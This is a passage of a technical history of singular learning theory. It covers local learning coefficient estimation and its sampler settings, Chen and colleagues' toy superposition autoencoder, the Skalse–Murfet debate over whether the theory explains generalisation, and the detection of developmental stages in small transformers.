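A loss trace, the plot of the recorded loss against the step number, shows whether a chain has run long enough. The loss should rise from its starting value and then level off. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is far too low. In their image and linear-network experiments, they discarded the first 90% of each chain.

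They also use MALA's acceptance probability as a diagnostic. They compute it on a fraction of the steps, perhaps one in twenty, without rejecting any, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average indicates large numerical errors, which a smaller step size would reduce. A higher one means larger steps could save time. Their appendix swaps these two remedies, contradicting its own explanation of what a low value means.

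If the pull γ is too weak, the chain can move into a region with lower loss than w*, and the estimate may be negative, even though the LLC itself cannot be. If γ is too strong, it outweighs the loss gradient, as in the w⁴ example. For chains that diverge or fall into lower-loss regions, Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10, along with smaller steps and longer chains.

In theory the inverse temperature β is fixed at 1/log n, but in practice researchers came to treat it as adjustable. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues write the estimator with a free β, which controls how much the loss counts relative to the pull. The sampled networks' average loss exceeds the original's by λ̂/(nβ), so a lower nβ measures the landscape at a coarser loss tolerance. In the examples w² and w⁴, the estimate is the same at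 every tolerance, but in real networks it may vary.

The software made low values of the multiplier nβ common. According to the documentation of Timaeus' *devinterp.slt package*, the default was the batch size divided by its logarithm, regardless of the size of the data set. For batches of 512 this is about 82, against 5,450 for the 60,000 examples in the calculations above. The 2026 version of the library, which Snell, Wind and colleagues (2026) describe in *DevInterp*, sets nβ to 30 in its example for language models, the value the original formula would give for a data set of only about 150 examples. Two estimates with different nβ are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same network.

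The library made the method available to alignment researchers in 2023, when the post *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* explained the estimator and announced the library with worked examples. The library reduced the procedure to a short piece of code, but using it still required judgement. Timaeus listed among the library's known issues that estimation was "more of an art than a science", and the 2026 documentation still warns that all sampling is sensitive to the settings.

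### First measurements on image networks

In the 2023 paper's one experiment on images, Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, using either SGD or entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to seek regions of low local free energy. They ran each optimiser 80 times and estimated the LLC at the end of training. The estimates were around 1,000 for both optimisers but lower for entropy-SGD, as they had predicted. Since entropy-SGD targets almost the same quantity that the estimator approximates, the result is mainly a check that the estimator works as intended.

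The estimates depended on the sampler's settings. As Lau and colleagues lengthened the chains from 100 steps to 1,000, the estimates kept rising, perhaps towards a limit, though the ranking of the two optimisers stayed fairly stable. An estimate of 1,000 also implies that the sampled networks had an average loss about 0.18 higher than the trained network, which misclassified fewer than one training image in 10,000. The sampler was therefore exploring noticeably worse networks, whereas the LLC describes what happens as the allowed increase in loss goes to zero.

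The 2024 revision moved to a standard image classifier, ResNet18, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Lau and colleagues varied one training setting at a time:

- the learning rate, SGD's own step size, from 0.005 to 0.2;
- the batch size, from 16 to 1,024;
- the momentum, the extent to which each step continues in the direction of earlier ones, from 0 to 0.9.

They trained each configuration with five random seeds and estimated the LLC every 1,000 or 2,500 iterations. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. This was consistent with many researchers' existing belief that these settings push SGD towards simpler solutions. The method also needed little compute. A training run with all its estimates averaged less than an hour and a half on a single GPU.

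However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of simplicity. Every run in the batch-size comparison lasted 100,000 iterations, so a network with batches of 1,024 processed 64 times as many images as one with batches of 16. The estimates rose during training in the MNIST experiment, so some of the differences between the ResNet18 runs may reflect how far training had progressed.

Only the relative values mean much here, because nobody knows the true LLC of a trained ResNet18 and the absolute numbers could not be calibrated against it. Lau and colleagues chose the sampler's settings in one calibration run for each set of experiments and then kept them fixed, so that estimates within a set would be comparable. The settings did not suit every network, and the researchers manually removed the few chains that diverged or gave negative estimates.

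The chains were also short for such small steps. They ran for at most 3,000 steps with ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, and nβ would be about 4,600 for the 50,000 training images. By the end of such a chain, the full-gradient calculation gives about 0.5 for a direction with loss w², but only 0.21 for 0.1w² and 0.03 for 0.01w². The true coefficient is 1/2 in all three cases. Using the same settings for every network does not remove this problem, because networks with gentler curvature would still get lower estimates. The ordering of the ResNet18 runs could therefore reflect differences in curvature as well as in degeneracy.

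## 2023: the first test, on a small autoencoder

Lau and colleagues could estimate the LLC of a ResNet18, but they had no true value to compare it with. In October 2023, Chen and colleagues studied a network with only 18 parameters, small enough that they could calculate some learning coefficients exactly and sample the whole posterior. They tested whether the posterior jumps between regions at the sample size the free energy formula predicts, and whether SGD training moves between regions in a similar way.

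Murfet told Filan that about a year before their interview, his own group had been sceptical because it was unclear whether the jumps would appear even in toy systems.

### Six features in a plane

The network is a version of the autoencoder in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. Superposition is their term for a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In the version that Chen and colleagues studied, each input is a list of six numbers. One of them, at a random position, is a random value between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. The network maps the list to a point in the plane and is trained to reconstruct the list from that point.

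Each feature i has a vector Wᵢ in the plane and a bias bᵢ, which makes 18 parameters in all. When feature i has the value x, output j is

ReLU(x·(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) + bⱼ),

where Wᵢ·Wⱼ is the dot product of the two vectors. Output i should equal x, and the other five should be zero. The loss is the total squared error, averaged over inputs.

If two vectors are at least 90° apart, their dot product is zero or negative, and ReLU removes any interference between the two features. Four vectors of length 1 at right angles, with zero biases, therefore reconstruct four features perfectly, but there is no room for a fifth. If the network outputs zero for the remaining two features, the squared error averages 1/3 on inputs where one of them appears. These are a third of all inputs, so the loss is 1/9, or about 0.111.

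Storing five features with some interference gives a lower loss. In a regular pentagon the vectors are 72° apart, so each feature also activates the outputs of its two neighbours. A negative bias suppresses most of this interference but also reduces the correct output, and longer vectors compensate for that reduction. In the best pentagon, the vectors have length 1.170 and the biases are −0.282. A feature with value 1 then produces 1.09 at its own output and 0.14 at each neighbour's. A feature with a value below about 0.67 causes no interference.

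A hexagon stores all six features. Its vectors are only 60° apart, so it needs longer vectors (1.321) and more negative biases (−0.618), and a feature with value 1 produces 0.25 at each neighbour's output. It still has the lowest loss, because reconstructing the sixth feature poorly is better than not reconstructing it.

### Why the critical points are polygons

Symmetry largely explains why the gradient of the loss is zero at certain polygons. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the loss depends only on the lengths of the vectors, the angles between neighbours and the biases.

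If all six vectors have the same length, the same bias and equal angles between them, then by symmetry the loss has the same derivative with respect to each angle. The angles must add up to 360°, so widening some means narrowing others by the same total, and the first-order effects cancel. This leaves two equations, one for the common length and one for the common bias. Chen and colleagues solved them numerically and found suitable polygons for networks with five, six, seven or eight features. They found no solution for numbers of features between 9 and 203 that are not multiples of four.

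A polygon with fewer corners than features can also be a critical point, provided the leftover vectors have length zero. If a leftover bias is negative, that output is always zero, and small changes to its parameters have no effect. If the bias is positive, it must equal 1/12. Each feature appears one time in six and has a mean value of 1/2 when it appears, so 1/12 is its overall average and the best constant guess.

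Chen and colleagues mark each such guess with a plus sign, so a 5⁺-gon is a pentagon whose leftover feature has a bias of 1/12. A minus sign marks a dead corner of a square, one with a bias so negative that its output is always zero, so a 4⁻-gon stores only three features. They list 18 families of critical points for six features and do not claim that the list is complete.

### Counting the fixed parameters

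Chen and colleagues derived exact coefficients for three of the 18 families. The last column gives a constant they use in the free energy calculation below.

| Critical point | LLC (λ) | Loss | Constant from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.624 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.628 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.378 |

Near each of these points, the loss is a sum of squares, so λ is half the number of squares. At the 6-gon, rotation is the only one of the 18 directions that leaves the loss unchanged. The other 17 each contribute a square, so λ is 17/2.

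At the 5-gon, the leftover feature adds three more free directions, two for the coordinates of its vector and one for its bias. That leaves 14 squares, so λ is 7. Moving from the 5-gon to the 6-gon fixes those three parameters, which raises λ by 3/2, to 8.5. The 5⁺-gon also has a λ of 8.5, because when the leftover feature's bias is positive, it must equal 1/12 and its vector must be zero.

These are the simplest kind of singular point, and Chen and colleagues note that the free energy formula then follows from much easier mathematics than Watanabe's. The squares are harder because the second derivatives of the loss at a 4-gon depend on the direction of approach, so the loss is not analytic there, and the theorem requires it to be. For a network with only four features, counting from different sides gives coefficients of 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5. Chen and colleagues have no exact coefficients for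 the squares in the six-feature network and use LLC estimates instead.

### Predicting the jump from pentagon to hexagon

The 5-gon has the lower λ and the 6-gon the lower loss, so the posterior should favour the 5-gon at small sample sizes and the 6-gon at large ones. Chen and colleagues predict the sample size at which this switch occurs by approximating the free energy of each region as nL + λ log n + c, where c is a constant.

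They assume that most of the difference in c comes from the prior, which is a standard Gaussian on every parameter. A parameter setting w then contributes ½‖w‖² to c. The 5-gon has five vectors, each with squared length 1.370, and five biases, each with squared value 0.080, so its contribution is about 3.624. The 6-gon's contribution is 6.378. The prior favours the 5-gon because its vectors are fewer and shorter.

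Setting the two free energies equal gives

0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.7535.

The left side is the 6-gon's advantage in loss, and the right side is its extra penalty from complexity and the prior. The solution is n = 601. The formula predicts a fairly gradual change, with odds of about 6 to 1 for the 5-gon at n = 500 and about 6 to 1 for the 6-gon at n = 700.

Without the constants, the predicted sample size would be about 445. If both regions had the same λ, as they would in a regular model, the log n terms would cancel and the prediction would be about 134. The difference in λ and the constants therefore both have a large effect, and Chen and colleagues say the constants are not well understood. Near the crossing, an error of 1 in the difference between the constants would move the prediction by about 55 examples.

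The paper is also inconsistent about a factor of ½, which multiplies the squared error in its probability model but is missing from the loss values and the calculation above. With the factor, the predicted sample size would be about 1,320. The paper's description of the sampling experiment refers to the model with the factor, so either the written definition is wrong or the prediction matches the experiment by coincidence.

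### Sampling the posterior

Chen and colleagues drew posterior samples with the No-U-Turn sampler, a standard method for models of this size. At each sample size n, they generated ten data sets and ran six chains on each one from random starting points. They discarded the first 500 steps of each chain, ran 5,000 more and kept every tenth, which gave 3,000 samples per data set.

They then sorted the samples into regions by counting the positive biases and the corners of the outline around the six vectors. This procedure misclassifies some samples. As a check, they grouped similar samples with a visualisation method that ignores rotations and the order of the features, and inspected examples from each group.

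The share of 6-gons overtook the share of 5-gons between n = 600 and n = 700, close to the predicted 601. Smaller versions of the network also behaved as expected. With four features, the square has zero loss, and it dominated at every n. With five features, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon, and the 4⁺-gon never dominated. The 4⁺-gon has a lower loss (0.057) than the plain square (0.067), but its extra complexity outweighs this advantage at small n, and the pentagon dominates at large n.

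The method worked only over a limited range of n. Below about 400, the posterior was so spread out that many samples resembled no known polygon or lay near a boundary between regions. At n = 4,000, chains stayed in whichever region they first reached, often that of the 5⁺-gon. Between these extremes, the experiment is good evidence that a Bayesian phase transition can occur at a moderate sample size, and that the difference in λ helps determine the n at which it occurs.

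### Opposing staircases in training

To study SGD, Chen and colleagues trained the six-feature network on 1,000 examples, with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005, for 4,500 passes through the data. They started each run near a 4-gon with a little added noise, because high-loss starting points make transitions easier to observe. Every 30 passes, they estimated the LLC with 500 steps of SGLD.

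In some runs the loss stayed level, dropped suddenly and levelled off again. Each plateau matched a polygon in the catalogue. The LLC estimate rose each time the loss fell, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases". In its main example the network went from a 4⁺⁺⁻-gon to a 4⁺-gon and then to a 5-gon. The LLC estimates in this table come from separate, more careful sampling at the polygons.

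| Plateau | Features stored | Loss | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻-gon | 3 | 0.153 | 4.1 |
| 4⁺-gon | 4 | 0.104 | 5.8 |
| 5-gon | 5 | 0.069 | 7.7 |

Most runs had no such transition. An appendix shows seven more that did, described as the only ones from 30 random seeds.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 400 runs at random samples from the posterior at n = 100 and trained each for 5,000 passes. These runs also settled on plateaus at the loss values of known polygons, even though they did not begin at a square the researchers had picked. The plateaus with lower loss had higher LLC estimates.

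*Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition*, a post about these results, describes the pattern as a restriction on growth, in which loss has to go down and complexity has to go up. But the pattern follows largely from the catalogue of known polygons. Its 18 families form 153 pairs, and in all but two, the polygon with the lower loss has the higher LLC estimate in the paper. This is because storing another feature lowers the loss and requires more parameters to take particular values. Almost any move from one known polygon to another with lower loss would therefore produce opposing staircases, whatever caused the move.

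Earlier studies of linear networks, which Chen and colleagues review, also found that gradient descent passes near a series of critical points, each with lower loss and higher complexity than the last. Those studies analysed the training dynamics directly and did not use the posterior.

Chen and colleagues used the same sampler settings for every LLC estimate because they could not know in advance which polygon a run would visit. At the most degenerate squares, the sampler moved into regions of lower loss, and some estimates came out negative. The researchers therefore relied only on the order of the estimates.

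This error could produce part of the staircase by itself, since a sampler that starts at a high-loss point has more chances to find a lower loss. The careful estimates avoided much of the problem by using smaller steps and discarding chains that escaped. They were 7.7, 9.9 and 9.0 for the 5-gon, 5⁺-gon and 6-gon, whose true values are 7, 8.5 and 8.5. Exact counts for the four-feature network also support the general trend, giving at least 4 for a square with four working corners and 0 when all four corners are dead.

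### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

The same polygons dominate the posterior and account for the plateaus in training. But Chen and colleagues say the transitions between polygons in the posterior need not correspond to those in training, because posterior mass can shift between two regions even if they are far apart or separated by a high loss barrier that SGD would have to cross.

The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis links dynamical and Bayesian phase transitions in one direction only. It holds that when training moves a network from one critical point to another, there is also some sample size at which the posterior shifts from concentrating near the first point to concentrating near the second. This Bayesian phase transition is the antecedent of the dynamical one.

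The jump from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the Bayesian transition that sampling supported most clearly in the six-feature model, never appeared in SGD training. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which allows Bayesian transitions with no counterpart in SGD. Chen and colleagues suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. Their formula for the loss near the 5-gon is consistent with this suggestion. It is a sum of squares with positive coefficients, so no small step away from the 5-gon lowers the loss.

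For the transitions that SGD did make, they used the free energy formula. All eight transitions they list lowered the loss and raised the LLC estimate, which is enough for the free energies to cross at some n if the constants are ignored. With the constants included, the plotted free energy curves suggested antecedents for six of the eight. The other two were inconclusive because their curves would cross at very small n, where slight changes in the coefficients or constants could remove the crossing.

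Five of the six transitions are less secure than the jump from pentagon to hexagon because they involve squares, for which the exact coefficients are unknown and the loss is not analytic. For the transition from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon, Chen and colleagues calculate a critical sample size of about 380, using a difference in λ of 2. The 5-gon's exact coefficient of 7 and the 4⁺-gon's estimated 5.8 differ by only 1.2, which would lower the critical size to about 240. Both sizes are below 400, where the paper advises against drawing strong conclusions from the match between formula and samples.

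In the remaining case, from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, both coefficients are exact. With the values in the first table, the formula gives a crossing at about n = 1,600. By then the 6-gon should hold more than 100 million times as much of the posterior as either of them. The paper still counts this as a transition because it compares two regions at a time, whether or not either dominates. SGD moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon with 1,000 training examples, where the formula still gives the 5-gon about 30 times as much of the posterior as the 5⁺-gon.

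## 2023: does the theory explain why networks generalise?

Several introductions to singular learning theory presented it as an explanation of why neural networks perform well on data outside their training set. In November 2023 Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had attended the Berkeley summit in June, disputed this in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Murfet conceded much of the criticism in the comments. Their exchange changed what the program's proponents claimed about the theory.

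### The claim in dispute

A large network usually has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data, so it could fit the data in many ways, most of which would fail on new data. Skalse gives the example of a network with 500,000 parameters that generalises well after training on 50,000 images of digits. He would expect a polynomial of degree 500,000, fitted to 50,000 points, to generalise very poorly.

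Redundant parameters only partly explain why networks generalise. Skalse points out that researchers can often train the same network to fit both the training data and randomly labelled test images. The network can therefore express functions that fit the training data and fail on everything else. Something must make training favour functions that generalise, and researchers call such a tendency an inductive bias.

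In June, Liam Carroll had offered Watanabe's theory as help with this puzzle in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, part of his series of explanatory posts. He began with a statistician who fits polynomials to noisy data from a quadratic. The statistician picks the quadratic because it has a lower Bayesian information criterion than a polynomial of degree 15 (62.80 against 87.22). Carroll argued that in a singular model this kind of selection happens during learning, through the competition between regions. The Bayesian prediction error falls as λ/n, and λ is at most half the number of parameters, so a singular model should do at least as well as a regular model of the same size.

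Carroll concluded that this is why neural networks can generalise well, then added "...sort of", because nobody had shown that SGD finds the regions the posterior favours. A commenter objected that Carroll also had no evidence that points with low λ were useful solutions. Carroll answered that the link to SGD was an open question but that the case was "really quite closed" in the Bayesian setting, though Skalse's criticism applies there too.

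### A machine that prefers x⁴

Skalse describes a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that computes

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The learner can express any polynomial of degree up to four and has ten more parameters than it needs. Its only training example is the point (1, 1). The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all pass through that point, and most people would call the constant 1 the simplest. Skalse says x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged there. The learner should therefore prefer x⁴ and generalise worse than an ordinary polynomial fit.

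The learner does have this bias. If each parameter is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the product of five of them is within 0.01 of zero about 51% of the time, compared with 1% for a single parameter. The constant term is therefore much more likely to be near zero than the coefficient of x⁴.

But λ does not reflect this bias. With only the point (1, 1), the loss is zero wherever the five coefficients add up to 1. Changing θ₁ can always compensate for changes in the other parameters, so λ is 1/2 everywhere on that surface. To tell the functions apart, suppose instead that the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients. The loss then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients, and each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, whether it is a single parameter or a product. All five functions therefore have λ = 5/2, and only the multiplicity m differs.

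Using the same parameter for every factor within a product repairs the example. The learner becomes θ₁x⁴ + θ₂²x³ + θ₃³x² + θ₄⁴x + θ₅⁵. A coefficient θᵏ that should be zero now contributes 1/(2k) to λ, while one that should be 1 still contributes 1/2.

| Function | λ, original | m, original | λ, repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 7 | 1.54 |
| x | 2.5 | 8 | 1.52 |
| x² | 2.5 | 9 | 1.48 |
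| x³ | 2.5 | 10 | 1.39 |
| x⁴ | 2.5 | 11 | 1.14 |

In the repaired version, x⁴ has the lowest λ, as Skalse intended. Murfet replied that he was not sure which function had the lower coefficient, but agreed that someone could construct a model with the property Skalse wanted. The argument requires only that such a model be possible. Whether a low λ goes with a simple function depends on how the model maps parameters to functions, and a designer can choose a mapping that gives either result.

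### Generalising relative to a built-in bias

From this Skalse concluded that singular learning theory cannot explain generalisation. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from its prior over parameters and its parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the parameters, and he claimed that the theory abstracts away from both. He called its generalisation theorem "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". The theorem guarantees good performance relative to the bias already built into the model. This helps only if that bias suits the problems people want to solve, and the theorem gives no reason to think it does.

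Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to part of this argument. The learning coefficient depends on the data distribution, the prior and the parameter-function map, so the theory does not ignore the map. The polynomial example even relies on this, since the odd coefficients come from an odd map. Foré found the λ/n law a very satisfying account of Bayesian generalisation. He suggested retitling the post to say that the deep learning community is interested in something other than what the theory currently provides.

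Foré is right about the definition, but Skalse's conclusion still holds with the definition corrected. The theorem derives the error from a given λ. To explain why neural networks have a useful bias, someone would also have to show that their λ is low for the functions that occur in practice.

Skalse also questioned whether the most singular points dominate the posterior. His example is the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on both axes, like x²y². With both parameters between −1 and 1, the region where this loss is below a small tolerance is a cross with arms of constant width. The square where |x| and |y| are below 0.1 therefore holds only about a tenth of the region, however small the tolerance. For x²y², the same square holds about 69% of the low-loss region at a tolerance of 10⁻¹², and its share approaches 100% as the tolerance goes to zero. The difference arises because min(|x|, |y|)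 has kinks and is not analytic. Skalse did not think kinks were a serious problem by themselves, since smooth functions can approximate ReLU, but he worried about results that need both an analytic loss and infinite data.

### Skalse's alternative

Skalse thought he already had the right explanation, which he had presented in an earlier post, *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. It has two parts:

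- Far more parameter settings give simple functions than complex ones. If someone picks a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a function f is very roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it.
- SGD behaves roughly like drawing at random from all the parameter settings that fit the training data and are not too far from the origin.

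Together these imply that training will probably find a simple function that fits the data. On this account, understanding generalisation requires studying the parameter-function map. Skalse argued that changing a network's architecture, which changes the map, often has a large effect on how it generalises, while changing the optimiser usually has a small effect.

The evidence for the claim about SGD comes from work Skalse had done with others. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) estimated how often SGD arrives at a given function that fits the training set. They compared this with the function's Bayesian posterior probability, which they approximated with Gaussian processes. Skalse took the results to show that these probabilities are quite similar. He therefore rejected the common criticism that singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning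 while practitioners use SGD. Carroll had cited the same paper in support of the theory.

The alternative was also incomplete. Skalse acknowledged that the existing results held for many measures of complexity and did not identify which one networks favour. He guessed that for fully connected networks the favoured measure is close to the size of the smallest logic circuit that computes the function. Later, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the architecture's built-in preference among functions and combined it with an approximate likelihood to separate the effects of architecture, training algorithm and data.

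### Two kinds of complexity

Murfet first replied that the learning coefficient λ and Kolmogorov complexity measure different things. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information it takes to specify a function from scratch, while λ measures how much more it takes to refine a parameter that is already almost right. λ also depends on how a particular model represents a given distribution, so the same function can have a different λ in another model.

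By the volume law, the number of bits needed to specify a low-loss region is a constant plus about λ bits for each halving of the tolerance. Suppose one solution has a constant of 20 bits and needs 2 more per halving, while another has a constant of 5 bits and needs 4 more per halving. After five halvings the totals are 30 and 25 bits, so the second solution needs fewer bits. After ten they are 40 and 45, so the first needs fewer. The learning coefficient λ is only the number of bits added per halving, while Skalse's account of generalisation depends on the total, including the constant.

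Skalse said he already knew that the two notions differ and had meant his example to show it. He argued that one cannot draw conclusions about inductive bias from the theory's kind of complexity alone. As far as he could tell, he and Murfet agreed on the technical claims. He suspected that they differed either on how important it is to understand inductive bias or on how much one can learn about it from the theory, and Murfet thought this was probably right.

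### Two questions about generalisation

Murfet separated two questions that people often treat as one. The first is how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, when the BIC would penalise it so heavily. The second is why neural networks, among all such models, generalise well on real data.

He thought singular learning theory came close to answering how generalisation is possible. The remaining steps were to show that the infinite-data limit is appropriate, that Bayesian error corresponds to the test error of a network trained by SGD, and that relative finite variance holds in the cases people care about. Skalse was willing to grant this answer but did not find the question very mysterious. He argued that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would consider every computable model, so having too many parameters is not obviously a problem.

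Skalse's learner has 15 parameters but λ = 5/2, the same as an ordinary polynomial with five free coefficients. If the truth is a polynomial of degree four or less, the two therefore have the same Bayesian error to leading order, given enough data. The theory correctly explains why the ten extra parameters do no harm. But it gives no reason to expect the truth to resemble x⁴ after a single data point, and Skalse was asking about small amounts of data.

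Murfet agreed that the theory had no deep answer to why neural networks generalise. It had specific results for networks with tanh units, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and Miki Aoyagi's forthcoming work on deep linear networks, where λ stays bounded however many layers the network has. He said researchers did not understand what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or even what they mean by "natural" data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism and that he could not have described it better. He later added a note to his post directing readers to Murfet's comment.

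Murfet still thought the theory reduced the problem. In one version of Watanabe's result, which averages the error of individual networks drawn from the posterior, the expected error is

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the best solution and ν is the singular fluctuation. To explain why networks generalise on natural data, one would then need to explain why L₀, λ and ν are low there. Skalse agreed that this reduction was relevant and not trivial, but thought that studying the parameter-function map would get closer to a solution.

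### Had the posts misled people?

Skalse complained that the explanatory posts blurred the two questions. As examples, he cited Carroll's title and a post by Jesse Hoogland called "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick". In that post, Hoogland equated complex singularities with fewer parameters, fewer parameters with simpler functions, and simpler functions with better generalisation. Skalse meant his polynomials to show that the step from fewer parameters to simpler functions fails.

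Murfet defended the details of both posts but called Hoogland's title "clickbaity". At the Berkeley meeting and elsewhere, he had met people who believed the theory had settled why neural networks generalise. He accepted the criticism of the messaging as fair and said that, to the extent the posts misled people, they did a disservice to the research.

Carroll was less apologetic. He said that almost nobody knew the theory when he wrote, and that he had not wanted to caveat the topic "out of existence" before readers understood it. He also thought that softening his title to say networks *can* obey Occam's razor would obscure the main point. Linear regression can also produce a simple model if its higher coefficients happen to be zero, but its posterior does not concentrate on such settings.

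Carroll considered the polynomial example "quite pathological" and expected λ to correlate reasonably well with Kolmogorov complexity in practice. Skalse agreed with both points for neural networks, but said the correlation was an extra assumption that does not follow from the mathematics. He had also argued that anyone who assumes it, along with a parameter-function map biased towards simple functions, no longer needs the learning coefficient to explain generalisation. Neither cited a systematic measurement of the correlation.

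Dmitry Vaintrob, another researcher in the discussion, defended the theorem that Skalse had called a sleight of hand. He agreed that its statements are only relative to a particular loss landscape, but thought they were informative and sometimes confirmed by experiment. He compared them to the rule that light takes the locally fastest route through a medium, which is a real prediction even if that route is not the simplest. He thought researchers should understand learning through the loss landscape before considering the complexity of functions. Skalse disagreed, saying that without assumptions about the parameter-function map, nobody can infer from the landscape how a network will generalise.

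They also disagreed about SGD. Vaintrob thought the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling mattered much more than many people realised, because networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise their examples even though a general solution exists. At the time he thought realistic data sets were large enough for the theory's approximations, but he later argued in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the errors at finite data can be very large.

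### A narrower claim

By the end of the exchange, Murfet saw the theory as useful for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure rather than for solving the puzzle of generalisation, though he thought this work might eventually lead back to that puzzle. Skalse agreed that the theory could help with phase transitions, since they would be hard to study through the parameter-function map alone. He said he would not be surprised if it gave a good account of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The research agenda from July already focused on phase transitions and emergent structure, so Murfet's concession about generalisation had little effect on the experimental program.

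When Filan raised the question again in 2024 with Skalse's post in mind, Murfet was still cautious, because nobody had systematically connected Bayesian error to the test error of a network trained by SGD. He suggested a more modest use for λ. When training could take either of two similar next steps, the free energy formula predicts which one the posterior favours, and researchers can check whether SGD takes the same one.

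Murfet also expected the gap between SGD and the posterior to seem "a little bit academic" if LLC estimates kept matching the structures that other methods find inside networks. The LLC describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, which is meaningful without reference to Bayesian learning. This is a reasonable defence of the LLC as a measurement, but it does not help explain generalisation, because the λ/n law holds only for Bayesian predictions.

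The stronger claim remained in circulation. The website of FAR.AI, which hosted the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* by Hoogland (2025), has two summaries of it. One describes a theory that "seeks to understand and predict" how AI systems generalise, while the other states that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize".

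## 2024: locating stage boundaries from training checkpoints

Chen and colleagues could locate the boundaries between their autoencoder's plateaus because they knew which polygons to look for. Nobody has such a list for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) needed a rule that finds the boundaries from LLC estimates alone in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They published the first version in February 2024 and revised it into 2025.

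They tried the rule on two small transformers. One is a language model with about 3 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on ordinary text. The other has about 50,000 parameters and was trained for 500,000 steps to do linear regression in context. Each input is a series of up to eight pairs (x, y) that follow the same random linear function plus noise, and the model predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs.

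### From checkpoints to boundaries

The procedure has five steps:

1. Save checkpoints throughout training.
2. Estimate the LLC at each one.
3. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method that treats the estimates as noisy readings of a smooth curve and infers the curve.
4. Compute the slope of that curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step.
5. Mark a boundary wherever the absolute value of the slope has a local minimum below a chosen threshold.

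The logarithm is there because the LLC estimate, like the loss, changes less per step as training goes on. Hoogland and colleagues found four boundaries in each run:

| Stage | Language model: last step | Change in LLC estimate | Regression model: last step | Change in LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | +26.4 | 1,000 | +21.4 |
| 2 | 6,500 | +22.5 | 40,000 | +149 |
| 3 | 8,500 | −1.6 | 126,000 | −12.3 |
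| 4 | 17,000 | +8.6 | 320,000 | −44.1 |
| 5 | 50,000 | +1.8 | 500,000 | +3.6 |

At four of these eight boundaries, the curve changes direction, so its slope passes through zero and the choice of threshold hardly matters. Each of the other four separates two rises or two falls. The slope may never reach zero there, so whether a pause counts as a boundary depends on the threshold. When the researchers relaxed the threshold for the regression model, they got four more candidates, at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000, which would make nine stages instead of five.

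### An example with ten checkpoints

The table below gives invented LLC estimates for ten checkpoints, each at twice the step number of the one before. The slope at a checkpoint is half the change in the estimate from the previous checkpoint to the next, so it measures the change per doubling of training time. The last column uses an average over three neighbouring checkpoints in place of the Gaussian process.

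| Step | LLC estimate | Slope | Slope after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | | |
| 200 | 19 | 8 | |
| 400 | 26 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 800 | 29 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 3,200 | 33 | 8 | 7.0 |
| 6,400 | 48 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 12,800 | 55 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 25,600 | 52 | −5 | |
| 51,200 | 45 | | |

Without smoothing and with a threshold of 2.5, the run has three stages. The boundaries are the pause at step 1,600 and the turn from rise to fall at about step 15,600, where the slope reaches zero. Lowering the threshold to 1 removes the first boundary and leaves two stages.

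Smoothing also makes the pause undetectable at the original threshold, because the lowest slope in that part of the run is now 3.3. Raising the threshold to 4 brings the boundary back, but at step 800 instead of 1,600, because the smoothed slope at 1,600 includes part of the steep rise after step 3,200.

If someone had saved only every other checkpoint, at steps 100, 400, 1,600, 6,400 and 25,600, the estimates would be 10, 26, 32, 48 and 52. These rise throughout, so neither boundary would be visible.

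Differentiating with respect to the step itself would distort the comparison between early and late training. The fall at step 25,600 is only 0.28 per thousand steps, while the slope at the pause is 1.8 per thousand. A threshold loose enough to classify the pause as flat would therefore also classify the fall as flat.

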